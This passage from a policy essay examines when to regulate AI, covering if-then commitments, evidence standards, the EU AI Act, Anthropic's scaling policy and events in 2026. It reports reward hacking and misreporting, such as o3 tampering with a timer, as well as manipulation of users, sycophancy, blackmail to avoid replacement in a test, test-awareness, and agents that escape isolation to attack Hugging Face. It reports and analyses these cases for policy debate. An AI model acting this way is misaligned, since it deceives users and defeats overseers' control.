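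Gans adds that a regulator needs alternatives to switch to. The nuclear industry settled on its main reactor designs partly because they suited the military, and by the time people wanted safer ones, the existing designs were well established. He suggests that governments pay for research on several kinds of AI, including some that few companies use. This would cost far less than building every kind at full scale.

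Experience since Collingridge wrote has been better than he feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies let millions of dirty cars onto the road but later cleaned them up. This worked because chemists already understood exhaust fumes and the damage built up gradually. Nuclear power and aviation have mostly stayed safe because engineers built in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment. Advanced AI only partly fits the pattern of nuclear power and aviation. A few companies train the largest models, but anyone with the right computers can run a published model.

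A law can also be hard to correct. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends that governments write regular reviews into the rules for any new technology, because they know little at first and the technology keeps changing. For extreme dangers, which leave no time to learn from experience, it recommends working through scenarios beforehand. It also warns that companies may evade a rule, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

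Scheduled reviews don't guarantee that a rule will change. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on air pollution every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 but didn't change it until 2008, when it lowered the limit by 90 per cent. Reviews need staff who understand the subject, which is one reason *Radical Optionality* urges governments to build that expertise before they need it. Rivalry between countries can also hinder revision. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments define the risks of AI to suit their contest with one another, and so learn less from each other's rules.

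### Promises made in advance

Conditional commitments are another way round the dilemma. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study of science fiction writers' predictions, made the case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, a developer that finds the dangerous ability has to delay the system until the promised precautions are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to be able to stop thieves from stealing it and users from getting that help. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, and joined the company after writing this.)

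People can promise to take precautions once AI reaches a certain ability without agreeing on when that will happen. Someone who thinks the ability is fifty years away can sign the same promise as someone who expects it next year, because the precautions require little until the ability appears. People can also argue about the threshold calmly, before anyone has a product to defend.

The worked example shows how reliable the test has to be. Return to the case where acting late costs 1,040, and suppose that a government spends 1 on preparing a test and a plan. If the test detects the danger, carrying out the plan costs 50. If it misses the danger with chance m, the expected cost is

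1 + 0.3[50(1 − m) + 1,040m] = 16 + 297m.

Deliberating and then acting early, with a 0.7 chance of success, costs 104.6, so the promise is better if the test misses the danger less than about 30 per cent of the time. Tests of most products would easily meet that standard, but nobody can be sure that a test meets it for an AI that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The other weakness is that a promise is hardest to keep when it matters most. A company that reaches the threshold first would have to stop while its rivals catch up, and it can rewrite a voluntary promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in their model a regulator never has a reason to abandon its speed limit, but they assume the regulator wants only what is best for society. Companies have other interests, and the record of capable AI includes what they did with their promises.

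### How much evidence to ask for

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, identifies an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition, from February 2026, describes AI's abilities as advancing quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma but puts more weight on speed. Even if nobody had an interest in defending the technology, evidence about one generation of systems could arrive after companies had replaced those systems with the next generation.

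In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should rest on credible evidence of risk and of which measures work. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024. He accepted that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but complained that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

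Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such arguments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Researchers find it easier to measure harms that have already happened, and companies decide how much outsiders can see of their systems. They also pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history shows that a government can't simply wait for evidence from companies that would lose money by providing it, though it doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are insincere, and many of them have no connection with the industry.

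They proposed that governments start with rules that produce evidence. They listed 15 aims for such rules, including making developers document their systems, let independent researchers examine them, and report serious incidents. Bommasani and his colleagues want much the same, including more disclosure and legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. So the two groups disagree less about what to do first than their papers' titles suggest.

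They could still disagree about what to do if the evidence remains unclear. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence for a rule that is expensive and hard to reverse, such as a ban on a whole line of research. It is much less reasonable to demand it for a rule that makes companies report accidents, since that costs little and a legislature can repeal it. Accident reports are also one of the few ways to get proof of harm, so a government that waited for proof before requiring them would have a harder time getting it.

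## What happened when capable AI arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million users within two months. People who had wanted to wait for advanced AI before debating its risks expected working systems to make the dangers clearer and easier to act on. Those who had wanted to start the debate earlier expected that, by then, time would be short and too many companies would have money at stake.

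### Whether advanced AI exists

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and was the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Volunteers ran it through several independent checking programs. The day after publication, they declared full confidence in the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

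Few people expected this. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the challenge that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI.

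The arrival of capable AI has not brought agreement, and Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that no such sign would. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

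Driving is a physical skill, so LeCun's example has little bearing on intellectual work. A better reason for doubt is that proofs are unusually easy to check. A company can train a model on a vast number of problems that a computer can mark, but no computer can reliably mark a business strategy or a legal negotiation. Alpöge also has a doctorate in mathematics and had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student, and it is unclear how much of the proof depended on him.

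Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, described testing AI on a wider range of tasks in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used "AGI" to mean a system that can match most experts at most intellectual work done on computers. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, a new model, to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of business students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

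The model also wrote a research paper that he thought was better than most second-year doctoral students would produce. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't register its methods publicly beforehand, though he had asked it to. He judged this to be "almost" AGI.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also describes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that a model has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that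 preserved its reasoning between steps. The model was the same both times, so at least one of those scores is a poor measure of what it can do.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that most such tests overstate AI's abilities because they use tidy tasks with clear answers. Using records from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks models can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap has been growing. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his conclusion may not hold for its models.

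Researchers are divided as well. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 of them in October about AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent thought it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. With so few respondents, the first figure could easily be wrong by eight points, and the survey took place before the Riemann proof. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He thinks models still need to learn continuously from experience, remember better and make fewer basic mistakes.

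On this evidence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work probably doesn't exist yet, though some systems come close enough for informed people to disagree. Researchers now have concrete systems to examine, which matters more for the argument about timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so extra time would now be useful.

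This is essentially McCarthy's and Hanson's position, except that Amodei thinks the wait is over. The comparison with bacteria is exaggerated, though. In 2022 and 2023 researchers, including some at Anthropic, found that chatbots tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and this tendency later caused real trouble. Amodei also had a commercial reason to oppose a pause in 2023, because Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

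### How early expectations have fared

Developers now regularly face a problem that Norbert Wiener described in 1960, in which a machine pursues a goal that only resembles what people want. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, for instance, the model tampered with the clock that measured the speed. Yet when METR asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time. Today's models can often state the right goal, but developers have not found a way to ensure they pursue it.

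McCarthy's remark that a machine might control its designer to get its reward has held up too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand by asking people to watch short videos of its attempts and pick the better one. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest normally.

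AI can also do harm simply by pleasing people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. It flattered people and praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

McCarthy's expectations about motives have held up less well. He thought machines were unlikely to develop goals such as freedom or power, because programmers would have to deliberately build them in. But models trained on human writing can imitate such motives without anyone intending it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company that planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive responsible in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in a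 real workplace.

He also expected people to devise adequate safeguards. So far the safeguards are partial, though they have improved. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every model they tried. This took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

Hanson was more accurate about how AI would progress than about when. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is now hard to defend, though not yet refuted. But no company has suddenly left all the others behind. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that switching to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, helped about as much as using seven times the computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 46. That falls between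 the 10 per cent gain that would have reassured Hanson and the hundredfold gain that would have alarmed him. Steady progress has also produced abrupt results, such as the Riemann Hypothesis being resolved about nine years before forecasters expected.

He also predicted that people would usually notice problems in time, and the flattering version of ChatGPT fits this well. The harm was visible, the company could reverse it, and people could recognise it without a theory from the 1970s. Dangerous behaviour may not always be so easy to see. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its responses sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. Bostrom's treacherous turn would require this ability to recognise a test.

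Some early work on safety did not fit the systems that companies eventually built. Many researchers had pictured a machine with an explicit goal that programmers would have to specify precisely, or a program that rewrote its own code to improve itself. Yudkowsky and others had discussed at length whether people could keep a very intelligent machine in a "box" and talk to it only through a screen, but OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the web less than four months after releasing it. MIRI, which had spent years on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, announced in 2024 that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public because it no longer expected research to solve the problem in time.

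Other early work was useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed how learning systems might exploit flaws in their rewards, and how people could supervise work they had no time to check. Amodei and his co-authors worked with weaker learning systems of the same general kind as today's. This supports Toby Ord's view that some technical research, but not most of it, is worth doing early.

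### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI by purpose and set strict duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. It contained no rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or screen job applicants. OpenAI had been selling access to one such model, GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, since the previous year. The drafters could have examined it but missed its importance, perhaps because few people used it.

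Before ChatGPT appeared, EU governments had already noticed that the draft AI Act lacked specific rules for general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' talks, added a clause that mostly excluded such systems from the law. On 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, ministers agreed on a text that would have applied some duties to these systems but left the details for later. Public interest then made the subject hard to postpone, and the European Parliament proposed much fuller rules in June 2023.

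By then some companies had a lot to lose. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which were home to promising AI firms, argued that the EU's AI Act should rely on voluntary codes instead of binding rules for the models themselves. Under the compromise reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and those that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must also, in most cases, test it for serious dangers and report accidents. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, so at least one part of the act follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

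The older part of the law has been harder to put into effect. The strict duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and more than 40 European firms had asked for a two-year delay. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

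The bill Europe drafted in 2021 left out the most important kind of AI, which is a reasonable point in favor of waiting. But because the bill already existed, European governments could agree on rules for ChatGPT's successors about a year after ChatGPT's release. The United States had no bill at a similar stage and still has no comparable federal law.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first well-known conditional commitment by an AI company. Anthropic promised that if its models became capable of certain kinds of harm before suitable precautions were in place, it would pause training until they were.

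The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger security and filters, as it had promised. These precautions cost money but didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It added regular public reports on risk but dropped the promise to pause whenever precautions were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one company stops and less careful ones continue. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the difference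 by 2026 was that the company had more to lose by pausing.

The change weakens the case for conditional commitments by a single company, but not for commitments that the law imposes on every company. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company was still willing to delay in November 2026, when it postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay was voluntary, so outsiders can't count on the company to do it again.

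### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.) METR investigated and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

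Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so this was the kind of early warning Hanson expected. It also combined Wiener's two dangers, because the agents pursued a score that only resembled what OpenAI wanted, and they finished before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

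Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet. He says that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

OpenAI responded by halting part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September another agent got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests. The pauses lasted weeks or months, and by early December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* already described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest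 leading model.

The debate's slogan came from an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted it in September. He proposed three steps: giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking an understanding with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI later allowed a form of it.

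At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can build its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one of the limits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of this rule with a wait of only 14 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic has postponed its next model by only six weeks.

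On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a committee of the board review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

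Some of the response has legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. A new government task force is considering how to apply existing liability laws. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. These measures could punish companies for past conduct, but none requires a company to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

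### Whether waiting worked

People who favoured waiting can argue that the July attack achieved in five months what six decades of argument had not. Before it, hardly any head of a leading AI company had called for slower progress in such definite terms. Proposals also became more specific, because people could ask which control had failed in a real case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei admits that even people who wanted good policies found them hard to design while AI's large effects were still in the future. He and other advocates therefore asked mainly for measures that would make it easier to act later, such as transparency rules. Hassabis still thinks it is too early for some rules, arguing that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports.

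People who favoured starting early can answer that most of this action came late and depends on the companies' goodwill. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's concern about commercial pressure but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law banning superintelligent AI, but Trump's administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation. Investors, companies and the government all expect to gain from continuing, which is an example of Collingridge's power problem.

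The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents gave governments and companies a reason to act, but much of the action after July also depended on people who had started early. METR grew out of a project that began in 2022, before ChatGPT, to test whether future models might be dangerous. When the attack happened, METR already had staff who knew how to investigate the agents, and it published its report 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack. If everyone had waited for a real incident, someone would first have had to hire and train those people.

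It is harder to say whether early debate could have produced binding rules sooner. Europe had some by 2025, and California passed a law that year requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, but neither stopped the July attack. Opinion among researchers has moved towards restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If legislators still do nothing after further incidents, it will be hard to argue that they were only waiting for evidence.

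### Whether early alarm started the race

Some critics argue that those who warned early about AI failed to slow it down and even encouraged ambitious people to build superintelligence, by telling them it was possible and would be enormously powerful.

There is good evidence that concern about AI's risks sped up its development to some extent. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, in 2010 through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Altman wrote in 2023 that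 Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

Research on safety also made AI more useful. The method that produced the deceptive robot hand came from researchers who wanted AI to follow human preferences. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times as large. OpenAI also used the method to turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT.

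Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, though, and founders like to describe their motives as noble. The race also had other causes. Neural networks began to beat rival methods at recognising images in 2012, and chips designed for video games made them cheap to train. Google, Meta and Baidu were investing heavily before OpenAI existed. Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot that it hadn't released. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released something like ChatGPT within a few years. Early alarm is therefore more likely to have made the race start sooner than to have caused it.

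The critics' point applies best to people who responded to the alarm by founding a company to try to build advanced AI first. American scientists who feared a German bomb had reasoned the same way in 1939. Amodei defends a version of this strategy. He says a careful company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety, because they compete with it for staff and customers, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

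Debating a technology's risks early may speed up its development, because people who raise an alarm can't choose who responds to it. This risk is smaller when the warning is about something nobody especially wants, such as a mirror bacterium, than when it is that whoever builds the machine will have unmatched power. But partly because of early warnings, the founders of several leading AI companies had thought about the dangers. Those companies hired safety researchers and published some of what went wrong, and companies unfamiliar with the arguments might have done neither.
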